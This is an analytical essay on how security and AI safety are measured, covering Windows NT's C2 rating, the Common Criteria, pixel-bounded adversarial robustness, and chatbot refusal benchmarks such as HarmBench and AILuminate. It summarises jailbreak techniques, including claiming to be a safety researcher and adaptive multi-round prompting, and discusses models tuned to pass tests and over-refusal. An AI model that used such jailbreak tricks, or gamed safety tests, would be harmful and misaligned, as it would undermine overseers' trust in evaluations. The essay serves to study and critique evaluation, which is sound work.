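On 31 July 1995 the centre gave Microsoft's Windows NT a C2 rating. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that the rating applied only when the system ran on a stand-alone machine with its floppy drive disabled. A Microsoft help page, *C2 Security*, confirms that the rating covered the base operating system and that networking was still being evaluated separately. Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* explains that the company left some components out to save time, not because they would have failed.

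The version of Windows NT that received the rating was already out of date. Microsoft's *Availability of C2 Security Compliant Windows NT* identifies it as version 3.5 with a particular set of updates, and version 3.51 was the latest release in June, a month before the rating (Microsoft's guide for reviewers, 1995).

Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly meant for stand-alone systems, so Microsoft was not being deceptive when it left out the network. The trouble was that customers relied on the result for networked systems. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reported that the Defense Information Systems Agency planned to install Windows NT on every system connected to a network of 6,500 nodes. According to a study the agency had commissioned, anyone who started a computer from a floppy disk could bypass the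 system's protections. The agency's chief information officer, who had approved the installations, did not know about this finding and said the agency looked to the NSA, which had "just certified Windows NT as a C2 system".

The NSA's rating was accurate for the two Compaq computers used in the evaluation, whose floppy drives did not work. Microsoft pointed out that software alone could not stop somebody with physical access to a machine. The Orange Book warned that a rating was not approval to use a system in any particular setting. But the official treated the rating as evidence of something the evaluators had not assessed.

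A later evaluation, of Windows NT 4.0, did cover networked computers, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations*.

### A customer that did not buy

The Orange Book was written in the expectation that vendors would start at C2, move on to B1, informally called "training wheels", and then build the highly secure systems the military wanted. Lipner's figures show 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products. Sixty were at C2 or B1, and only 15 were at B2 or above.

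Government departments were partly to blame. They would ask for strong security when inviting bids and then waive the requirement, because the secure product was expensive and outdated by the time it was ready. Export controls kept sales low, which kept the price high. SCOMP sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When its maker, Honeywell, looked into a successor, the company's marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% more than B3 would.

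Businesses did not want the labels either, and even the military found them awkward. An experiment at the Naval Research Laboratory showed that a message system based on Bell and LaPadula's rules was almost unusable.

C2 systems were much more widely adopted because a 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use them. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through the evaluation, so government customers could hardly avoid buying a C2 system. The higher classes never had enough users for lock-in to occur.

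The Defense Department chose a measure that fitted its own problem, protecting secrets on a shared mainframe, and assumed that everyone else had the same problem or soon would. Industry influence cannot explain this mistake, because the department had expert advice and no product to protect. Independence from industry prevents one kind of distortion, but the people choosing a measure can still misjudge what other users need.

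Lipner concludes that the criteria did more harm than good because they led researchers and vendors into unproductive approaches such as compulsory labels. He accepts that C2 may have raised the general standard of commercial products, though vendors might have added the same features anyway. His verdict on labels now looks too harsh, since Android phones keep apps apart with SELinux, a system of compulsory controls that he considered a specialist tool in 2014. Android uses these controls to contain untrustworthy programs, however, rather than to separate people by clearance.

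### The Common Criteria

The American centre evaluated only American vendors' products, so other countries set up their own schemes. Companies that sold internationally then had to have their products evaluated twice. At the end of the 1990s, an international scheme called the Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and its main European counterpart.

The Common Criteria also separated what a product does from how thoroughly somebody has checked it, two things that the Orange Book had combined. Under the Orange Book, only a product with all the features of B3 could receive the scrutiny of A1. That ruled out simple devices, such as a one-way link between two networks, even though they are the easiest to verify. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor states which security functions the product has, which threats it should resist and what conditions it assumes. A laboratory then checks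 these claims at one of seven assurance levels, from basic testing at level 1 to a formally verified design at level 7.

A higher level means more evidence that the claims are true, but the claims may be modest. Suppose one vendor claims that its firewall withstands skilled attackers, and the firewall passes at level 2. Another vendor claims only that its firewall prevents careless mistakes by staff, and that firewall passes at level 4. The first firewall may well be safer, despite its lower level.

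Windows 2000 passed at level 4 in 2002. The requirements it met assumed that users were well managed and not hostile. They were derived from C2, so the old C2 requirements remained in use after the Orange Book itself was retired. The tested configuration could include a network, but The Register (2002) pointed out that every system on it had to run Windows 2000, and remarked that security certifications tend to lose their value in the real world.

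Supporters of separating functions from assurance could say that it made the limits of a rating explicit and let customers ask for whatever they needed, including integrity. By 2014, 17 countries were carrying out evaluations and another nine accepted the results. But one of the people behind the Orange Book told MacKenzie and Pottinger that buyers would "pick and choose" and get badly hurt. The old classes were deliberately simple, so that an ordinary programme manager could use them without understanding the details. Windows NT had already shown the danger of that simplicity, but an official who had not checked what a two-character grade covered was unlikely to study a long list of claims and assumptions.

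Neither side's argument settles whether evaluated products were harder to attack. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began finding security flaws in commercial software, and Lipner reports that evaluated products did no better than others. By 2005 some of the national bodies running the scheme were questioning whether it worked. They eventually decided that detailed examinations based on design documents brought no benefit and switched to narrower tests of whether specified security features functioned correctly. In 2014 the American body announced that broad evaluation of operating systems was not worth its cost.

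Narrower tests should be quicker and give more consistent results, which helps when a product changes every few months. They are less suited to finding the flaws attackers use, which often lie in behavior that the program's specification doesn't cover.

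## Image classifiers: robustness as resistance to tiny pixel changes

Designers of secure computers had learned that a failed attack proves little. In the 2010s, researchers met the same difficulty with image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues made a leading classifier mislabel pictures it had labelled correctly by changing the pixels so slightly that people usually saw no difference. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

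People wanted classifiers that an attacker could not fool. Within a few years, most papers on defences were measuring a narrower property, whether a classifier's output stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a small fixed amount. Enough time has passed since those early results to judge the measure's strengths and faults.

### The definition and the training formula

The definition has to limit how much an attacker can change the image. An attacker who replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog will change the classifier's answer, but the new answer is correct. Researchers therefore allow only changes too small to alter what the picture shows.

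A digital colour image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255. A common limit on changes to these numbers, written ε (epsilon), is 8/255, which lets each number move by at most 8, so 200 could become anything from 192 to 208. A classifier is robust at an image if no combination of changes within the limit alters its answer. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) calls this property local robustness, since it concerns one image at a time.

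Tiny changes to an image can do damage when many of them add up. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, a model that relies on many weak clues is vulnerable to a change that pushes all of them in the harmful direction at once. For example, each image in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Suppose a simple classifier scales those numbers to between 0 and 1, multiplies each by either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. Changing one number by 8/255 moves the total by only 0.0003. Changing all 3,072 by that amount in the worst direction moves it by about 0.96, which could easily change the classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog". Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.02, because most of it would cancel out.

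*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) turned the definition into a way of training a network:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε in size

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's set of changes and θ is the network's set of adjustable values. The loss, L, is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner step searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the network to do better on the altered image. Ordinary training has only the outer step, on unaltered images.

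### Why researchers adopted it

Once somebody has chosen ε and collected labelled images, a computer can do the rest of the test without anyone having to look at the altered pictures and decide whether an attack was fair. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* also pointed out that the formula is useful in practice because it gives both a clear goal and a number for how close a classifier comes to it.

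That number is robust accuracy, the share of test images on which a classifier answers correctly under every permitted change. Calculating it exactly is usually impossible. Each number in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values within the limit, so a single image has as many as 10^3,780 permitted versions. Researchers can still find upper and lower bounds. If an attack fools a classifier on 300 of 1,000 images, including those it already got wrong, its robust accuracy is at most 70%. If a mathematical proof shows that the classifier is correct under every permitted change to 500 of the images, its robust accuracy is at least 50%. The Orange Book had set this kind of proof as a goal for whole computer systems, and it was possible here because the definition of an attack was so narrow.

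Researchers also had a scientific motive for studying robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) noted that an attacker could often reduce a classifier to random guessing even if it normally outperformed people, which suggested that machines and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways. A researcher could want to close that gap without having any particular attacker in mind.

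In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that in well over fifty recent papers on defences, nearly all of those they surveyed, the attacker received a randomly drawn image and could change it only within a fixed mathematical distance. No comparable count exists for the much larger literature that followed. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the number of papers on adversarial examples at more than 3,000, but that total includes papers that don't use this definition.

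### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, because they could not tell from published papers which defences worked. Many defences had made the usual attacks fail without making the models robust. RobustBench runs the same four attacks, known together as AutoAttack, against every model. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for almost all models.

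The leaderboard took its values of ε from earlier papers, including 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. It also excluded three kinds of classifier: those that give an attacker no usable signal about how to change the pixels, those that include randomness, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each image. Croce and colleagues explained that no standard attack could test these reliably, and that such designs often only hide a weakness. They acknowledged that randomness can improve robustness and that the exclusions might bias the leaderboard, which left out even effective defences if they were too hard to test.

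In the 2021 edition of the paper, the best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 models on the leaderboards for pixel changes, and the best CIFAR-10 model had reached 75.28%. The newest CIFAR-10 entries dated from 2024. After more than a decade of research, the best listed model still misclassified about a quarter of these small images, either unaltered or after an attacker made nearly invisible changes.

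Bunzel compared the 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs. Papers on defences seldom report this comparison. A buyer who chose a model by robust accuracy alone could end up with one that makes more mistakes in everyday use.

### Attackers who need not hide

Gilmer and colleagues objected to the standard rules because they could find no compelling case of a real product or service whose attacker would have to make changes that people could not see. Most of them worked at Google, and one, Ian Goodfellow, had co-written some of the early research on adversarial examples.

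The most common example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no expertise and always works. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop or re-film the picture to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers draw images from scratch, so there is no original to compare them with. Subtlety helps some attackers avoid detection for longer, but they can still use a visible change if an invisible one fails.

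The measure is also a poor guide to what people can see. If a whole picture moves sideways by one pixel, hardly anyone will notice, but most of its pixel values change, many by a lot, so the shifted picture usually falls outside the limit. Raising ε does not solve this, because a larger limit also admits plainly visible changes.

Gilmer and colleagues objected to papers that presented results on small changes as security, though they accepted studying such changes for scientific reasons. Their stop-sign example shows how a classifier that resists invisible changes but misreads ordinary signs more often could make a car less safe.

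### From one kind of change to another

A defence against tiny pixel changes would be more useful if it also protected against other changes. The arithmetic gives little reason to expect this. RobustBench has a second leaderboard that limits the total distance between two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On the 0 to 255 scale, its CIFAR-10 limit is 127.5. An attacker can spread this distance over the whole picture or spend it all in one place:

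| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | Largest single change (limit 8) | Total distance (limit 127.5) | Which limit allows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number moves by 8 | 8 | About 443 | Only the limit on single changes |
| One number moves by 120 | 120 | 120 | Only the limit on total distance |
| The picture shifts sideways by one pixel | Usually far above 8 | Usually far above 127.5 | Usually neither |

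*Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) tested networks trained to be provably robust when each pixel could change only slightly. When the limit was instead on the total change across all pixels, the proof guaranteed correct answers on fewer than 1% of test images. Yet attacks within that limit failed on many of the images, so the networks may have resisted both kinds of change even though the guarantee covered only one.

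In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested ImageNet defences against attacks absent from the models' training, including four they had invented, and found that the defences gave little protection.

RobustBench's main rankings could not have revealed this, because the benchmark is designed to test models on the same kind of pixel change they trained on. That is a fair way to check a developer's claim, and an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, drew criticism for doing otherwise. But it means a developer can do well by preparing for only one kind of change. RobustBench also has separate leaderboards for common image corruptions, which imitate natural changes, but these measure average performance and involve no attacker.

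### The case for a narrow problem

Researchers who accept that the definition is artificial give the best defence of it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call resistance to small pixel changes a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness, and Croce and colleagues use almost the same words. A classifier that fails this test has an obvious fault, even though passing would not make it safe.

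An exact rule also makes false claims easy to expose. Gilmer and colleagues reported that later attacks had shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors claimed. Nicholas Carlini, one of Rando's co-authors, had helped to carry out those attacks. A critic could refute a defence by producing altered images within the agreed limit that fooled the classifier. The inventors could not reply that the attack was unrealistic or the output not harmful, because the definition required neither realism nor harm. Critics could not refute tobacco companies so simply, because the smoking machine's readings were correct under the rules of the test.

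Rando and colleagues contrast this with attacks on chatbots, where "harmful" has no formal definition and an attacker can type anything. Researchers often use another language model to judge the results, and that model can be wrong or open to attack itself. Many companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers cannot repeat a test. Automated searches reliably found the strongest attacks on image classifiers, but people still found stronger attacks on chatbots than automated methods did. Rando and colleagues conclude that researchers have little hope of solving this larger, vaguer problem if they cannot solve even the small, exact one for image classifiers.

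This conclusion is the weakest part of the defence, because the exact problem is not always an easier version of the real one. A car without a robust classifier might still handle an altered stop sign by consulting a map or slowing down at every junction. For such a system, it looks doubtful that pixel robustness is even necessary. Rando and colleagues themselves present the opposing view that researchers who dropped artificial limits when studying chatbots have begun to tackle real security.

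The two camps partly agree. Gilmer and colleagues accept studying the narrow problem as science, and Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a vaguely defined attack can be worthwhile when the danger is clear and immediate. Both want researchers to say whether they are trying to secure a real system or understand how classifiers fail.

### Research and standards in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers have moved on to language models, but those who still work on image classifiers have largely kept the old definition. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) still limits an attacker to changes within a fixed distance. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) uses four ImageNet models trained with a limit of 4/255, and another 17 from RobustBench, to argue that robust models need not sort images as people do. This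 partly resembles lock-in, because researchers who use the old limit can compare their results with those of many existing models. But no company or law forces them to use it, and critics among them have published alternatives.

International standards have adopted part of this definition. ISO/IEC (2021), a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, includes methods for finding the largest region around an input in which a network's answer stays the same. ISO/IEC (2023), a standard on mathematical proofs of robustness, gives the example of checking whether a network's label changes when one pixel does. It says that people verify properties around a single image more often than properties of all possible inputs because the former are "easier to specify", but that a guarantee for one test image does not extend to the others. The standard also covers other kinds of changes, such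 as rotating a picture of a car by up to five degrees.

The closest match is in ISO/IEC (2025), a draft on statistical testing dated 8 December 2025. It defines robustness broadly, as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", and discusses weather, unfamiliar accents and worn sensors. But its short section on adversarial robustness suggests, as an option, measuring how often a network misclassifies inputs under "a fixed maximum input perturbation", which is essentially the researchers' measure. The draft sets no value for the maximum, so a developer could improve the score by choosing a very small one, although the draft requires developers to justify the changes they test and the thresholds they set.

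The pixel definition has so far had less influence on European law. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, interprets this to include working as intended when people deliberately try to bypass their safeguards. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted as of November 2025 was the 2021 technical report, which the paper calls highly generic.

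A draft European cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has sections on identifying relevant adversarial attacks, stating what the attacker knows and setting acceptance criteria. Gilmer and colleagues had asked researchers to begin with the first two. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, summarizes the draft's scope and describes adversarial examples as inputs "designed to cause the model to make a mistake", without limiting the size of the change. Work on a separate European standard for robustness began only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

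## Chatbot safety benchmarks: measuring refusals

A fixed limit on pixel changes made claims about image classifiers easy to check, but chatbots have no equivalent limit. The public wants to know whether a chatbot will hurt its users or help somebody hurt others. Refusal benchmarks measure only how often the chatbot gives forbidden answers to a prepared list of dangerous requests.

### How the score works

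Researchers build a refusal benchmark by listing hazards, such as violent crime and self-harm, and writing requests for each one. They send the requests to a model, and a judge labels every answer as harmful or acceptable. The judge may be a person, but a language model is cheaper and faster. The score is either the share of answers labeled harmful or the share labeled acceptable. For jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output.

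In February 2024, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench to make such scores comparable. Researchers had been testing jailbreaks with their own lists of requests and their own ways of judging the answers. HarmBench provided a shared list of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and a language model trained to judge the answers. The team used it to compare 18 kinds of attack on 33 models and defences. They found no attack that worked against every model and no defence that stopped every attack. They also had to fix the length of the answers, because the attack success rate could change a lot when a model wrote more.

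The number of attempts matters even more. If a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 400 requests, its attack success rate is 5%. If an attacker tries ten times, with an independent 5% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report 5% and 40% for the same model because they allowed different numbers of attempts.

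The ten attempts may not be independent, however. If the same 20 requests always work and the other 380 never do, the rate stays at 5% however often they are repeated. The first model occasionally complies with any of the requests, while the second fails on 20 specific ones, which its developer could fix. Testing each request only once would not distinguish the two models.

Another option is to measure how much an attack costs. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI launched a ranking of four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Measuring cost avoids having to choose between one attempt and ten, but the result depends on the testers' skill.

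### AILuminate and its grades

MLCommons, a non-profit best known for tests of computer speed, is trying to turn the refusal benchmark into an industry standard called AILuminate. It released version 1.0 in December 2024. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe its 12 hazard categories:

- **Physical hazards:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
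- **Non-physical hazards:** non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy.
- **Hazards that depend on context:** sexual content, and specialised advice on health, law, money or elections.

The official test has 1,000 secret prompts for each category, and developers can practise on another 12,000. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something dangerous. Others imitate a user who knows a simple trick, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. None imitates an expert who adapts each attempt to the model's last reply. In a related study, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% by adapting them in this way over fewer than five rounds.

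A group of language models judges the answers. MLCommons keeps their identities secret, so that developers cannot use the same models as a filter and get a perfect score. It then compares the share of harmful answers with that of a reference system:

| Grade | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all answers |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
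| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons bases the reference rate on the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It uses the worse of their two scores. Every grade except the top one therefore depends on how well these small models do. Suppose the reference rate is 2% and a chatbot gives harmful answers 0.9% of the time, which earns it Very Good. If the small models later improve and the reference rate falls to 0.5%, the same chatbot has 1.8 times the reference rate and drops to Fair.

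This rule makes the test stricter as the technology improves, without the kind of legal procedure that kept the 1971 chemical limits in place. But a grade alone doesn't show how much harm it allows, because "Good" could mean one harmful answer in 50 or one in 500, depending on the reference. And at least two of the small open models always earn Good or better, however badly they behave.

The judge's mistakes also affect the grades. MLCommons designed the judge to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this does limited damage because the reference system suffers from the same errors, but the errors can still change a grade. Suppose a chatbot's true rate is 1% and the reference system's is 2%, so the chatbot should get Very Good. If the judge also flags 2% of acceptable answers, the measured rates are about 3% and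 4%. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the chatbot gets only Good. The errors pull every system towards the middle grade. If the judge wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 500, even a perfect chatbot could not get Excellent.

### Who writes the test and who may come to rely on it

The companies whose models AILuminate grades helped to write it. Ghosh works at the chipmaker Nvidia, and the other authors include employees of Google, Meta, Intel and Qualcomm, along with many academics and a member of the European Commission's AI Office. The three chairs came from Google, Stanford and the Eindhoven University of Technology. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose staff have taken part in the working group. Sponsors help fund the project, and those that supported version 1.0 could choose to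 have their systems included in the first results. Anyone could join the group, but it held no public comment period.

Little evidence suggests that these companies made the test easy for themselves. No system earned a grade of Excellent from version 1.0. Developers may not train a model to refuse the listed topics selectively, and MLCommons can permanently ban those who break its rules. Tobacco companies faced no comparable restrictions when they redesigned cigarettes for the smoking machine. If the companies did influence AILuminate in their own favour, they probably did so through the choice of hazards rather than the difficulty of the questions.

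MLCommons has since extended the benchmark. It added French in version 1.1 in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), and announced updated grades that May (MLCommons, 2025). Later in 2025 it released a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, which compares a model's ordinary score with its score under attack. MLCommons calls the difference the "Resilience Gap" in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. A model with a smaller gap can still be less safe. For example, a chatbot that goes from 10% harmful answers to 12% under attack has a smaller gap than one that goes from 1% to 5%, but it gives more harmful answers in both conditions.

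MLCommons tested 39 systems for the draft and withheld their names. None did better under attack than without it, and none was rated above "Good" for resisting jailbreaks. MLCommons also warned that the judge's error rates were "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". It planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark in early 2026, but its website still listed only the draft in June.

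Buyers may start to rely on the grades before these problems are solved. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, that will condense the results into a "risk label" for managers and other non-specialists. It invited organisations to use its benchmarks and labels when they assess suppliers. If large buyers do so, developers will need a good label to win their contracts, even though no law requires one. The programme will also supply practice tests "to guide iterative model tuning", which could make models safer or only improve their test results.

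Two formal standards now cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, and MLCommons is helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard on what makes a benchmark useful. This gives the publisher of a leading benchmark a say in how others will judge benchmarks. The tobacco industry's research body had a similar position on ISO's smoking committee, also because the people who run the tests know most about them. MLCommons instead draws a comparison with car crash ratings, and invites companies to help shape standards that "will define AI reliability for the next decade".

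### What a refusal score leaves out

In AILuminate's category for specialised advice, a label can be a poor guide to harm. The benchmark's judges accept any answer about medicine, law, money or voting that includes a suitable disclaimer, and they do not check whether the advice is correct. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose can pass if it adds "consult a doctor", while one that gives the right dose without a disclaimer fails. A judge needs expert knowledge to find a medical error but can spot a disclaimer at once. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark does not cover.

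They also accept that testing one prompt and one answer at a time misses harm that builds up over a long conversation. A lonely user who talks to a chatbot every night may come to depend on it without receiving an answer that breaks a rule. Even single answers can be hard to judge when the user is vulnerable. MLCommons asked psychiatrists at Stanford to review answers about suicide and self-harm, because ordinary raters may not notice what is wrong with those answers.

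*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations of several turns. A language model judged whether each chatbot showed particular good or bad behaviours. The chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable one in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting the user's own learning, where they avoided the undesirable behaviour just 16.3% of the time. A refusal benchmark would not detect a chatbot that does a student's homework too readily. But the users were also simulated, so the results describe how chatbots behave, not how they affect people.

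Refusing too often is also harmful. A chatbot that declined every request would get a perfect score on AILuminate because it gave no harmful answers, but it would be useless to a nurse asking about an overdose. The XSTest benchmark checks for excessive refusal with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that averages five benchmarks, includes both XSTest and HarmBench. Averaging them discourages blanket refusal, but the average alone doesn't show whether a model lost points for giving harmful answers or for refusing harmless requests.

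Refusal benchmarks also test one model at a time, whereas companies increasingly use groups of AI agents that divide up a task. Such tests would not reveal whether a group behaves less safely than any of its members would alone, which could happen, for instance, if each agent left a problem for another to deal with.

### Safety scores and general capability

A benchmark with "safety" in its name may mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues collected many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the main pattern shared by several sets of scores. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the two rankings are identical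 and 0 means they are unrelated.

The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* lists seven other tests for which Ren and colleagues found high correlations. A developer can raise its score on such a test just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

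None of those nine tests is a refusal benchmark. Ren and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks was much less correlated with general capability, so their study reflects fairly well on refusal tests. Five of the researchers had also worked on HarmBench, a refusal benchmark, but anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation.

A low correlation with capability is weak evidence that a safety test is valid, because random scores would also be unrelated to capability. A high correlation does not prove that the test is worthless, since a model that understands medicine better may give safer medical advice. A more capable model can also score as less safe. When MLCommons tried out questions that combined text and images, some open models looked "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. A more capable version of the same model might understand the request and answer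 it.

A correlation between total scores cannot show which questions produce it. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 released a method for identifying those questions. *BenchMIRT* describes the method as a prompt-by-prompt audit of benchmarks. Designers could use it to remove questions that mainly test reasoning and keep those that reveal something about safety.

### Do AI tests change too fast to lock in?

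A laboratory can run a new chatbot benchmark in a few days, whereas a typist needed weeks to learn a new keyboard. Old tests also quickly become too easy for new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists as "legacy evaluations" two tests of expert knowledge that developers recently treated as very hard, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025 *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cited MMLU, a general knowledge test, as a much-criticised benchmark that was still in use. Artificial Analysis has since retired MMLU-Pro, a harder version, but still runs a multilingual version of MMLU.

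Many of the replacements are new versions of existing tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has succeeded version 2.1, FrontierCode 2.0 has succeeded version 1.1, and the firm has replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond in its main index. These rapid updates make the tests harder without necessarily changing what they measure. They are also capability tests, which become useless once every model succeeds. AILuminate's relative grades can keep distinguishing between models for much longer.

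The hazard categories may last longer than any set of prompts, because prompts are easy to replace, while changing a category means relabelling data and retraining the judges and filters that use it. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) organised its suite around violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, and most of these have a close counterpart in AILuminate. The jailbreak benchmark uses AILuminate's 12 categories and its grading rule with new prompts. Meta also based Llama Guard 3, a program that filters harmful chatbot output, on MLCommons' list of hazards.

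Some of this continuity is harmless because violent crime and child abuse belong on any sensible list of hazards. Two or three years is also too short to prove lock-in. But the decision to test one answer at a time helped determine which hazards were included. MLCommons explains that AILuminate leaves out hazards that require longer or repeated interactions, such as bias. A company that bases its filters and purchasing rules on that list may stop looking for hazards the list omits.

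In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft describe a case in which researchers kept using a test after its faults were known. They report that RealToxicityPrompts has become the accepted standard for measuring toxic language, and that larger test suites include it. The benchmark relies on Perspective API, an automated scoring service with known biases. Researchers will soon have to replace the service, but only because its owner is closing it.

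In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) investigated whether a few institutions dominate benchmarking. They measured each benchmark's influence by its citations and its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and divided the credit among its authors' institutions. Three of the 424 institutions held nearly half of the credit, and the leading one held 31%. Concentration did not clearly rise or fall over the period they studied.

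Those figures are not fully consistent. The researchers also report a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of all the shares, as 0.042, but a single share of 31% would contribute 0.096 on its own. They had to use a language model to guess where many authors worked, and only a small part of their sample dealt with safety. Influence over benchmarks is probably concentrated, but how concentrated is uncertain.

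Cebrian and colleagues also built a simulation whose results support sceptics of lock-in. In each of 10,000 steps, an evaluator either chose an existing benchmark, with a preference for popular ones, or occasionally published a new one. Without new benchmarks, a single one came to dominate, but its dominance collapsed when the chance of a new one reached about 1 in 10,000 per step. Penalising overused benchmarks made little difference. The collapse is surprising because that rate produces an average of only one new benchmark in the whole run. The simulation also treats every new benchmark as a real alternative, even if it uses the same kind of question as the old one.

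Kaiyom and colleagues cite a review by Röttger and colleagues that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. By March 2024, researchers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models.

*Between Rigor and Reality* reports interviews, held between November 2025 and January 2026, with five developers of safety benchmarks, four in industry and one at a university. All five knew that a benchmark can go out of date, but only one updated theirs regularly, and set an expected expiry date for each set of prompts. The other four had not changed their benchmarks since publishing them and had no plans to, because they lacked the time, the money or any reason to think it would matter. One had meant to keep improving a benchmark but never found out whether anybody was using it.

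The interviewers found their participants through professional contacts and social media, so these five people cannot represent the field. Still, their accounts suggest that a benchmark can stay in use because nobody is responsible for withdrawing it, a cause of persistence that David's history of the typewriter does not include. The field has no agreed rules for when to revise or retire a benchmark, and other researchers can keep citing it and reusing its prompts.

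The interviews also suggest that public benchmarks have not changed what "safe" means to the companies themselves. Participants in industry based decisions about their own products on internal tests, attacks by their own staff, records of real conversations and user complaints rather than on published benchmarks. They revised their own methods constantly. One participant saw published safety benchmarks as partly a public relations exercise that lets a company declare its product "okay". Companies rarely share their internal results, so a buyer or regulator who wants to compare chatbots usually has only the public scores to go on.

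## Frontier models: testing for dangerous capabilities

A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to fulfil them, and its refusals offer no protection if an attacker gets round them or steals the model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, therefore also run dangerous-capability tests. These measure whether a model can carry out serious harm or help someone else do so, regardless of whether it is inclined to. The public wants to know whether releasing the model will lead to a disaster, which is harder to test.

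### How a company framework works

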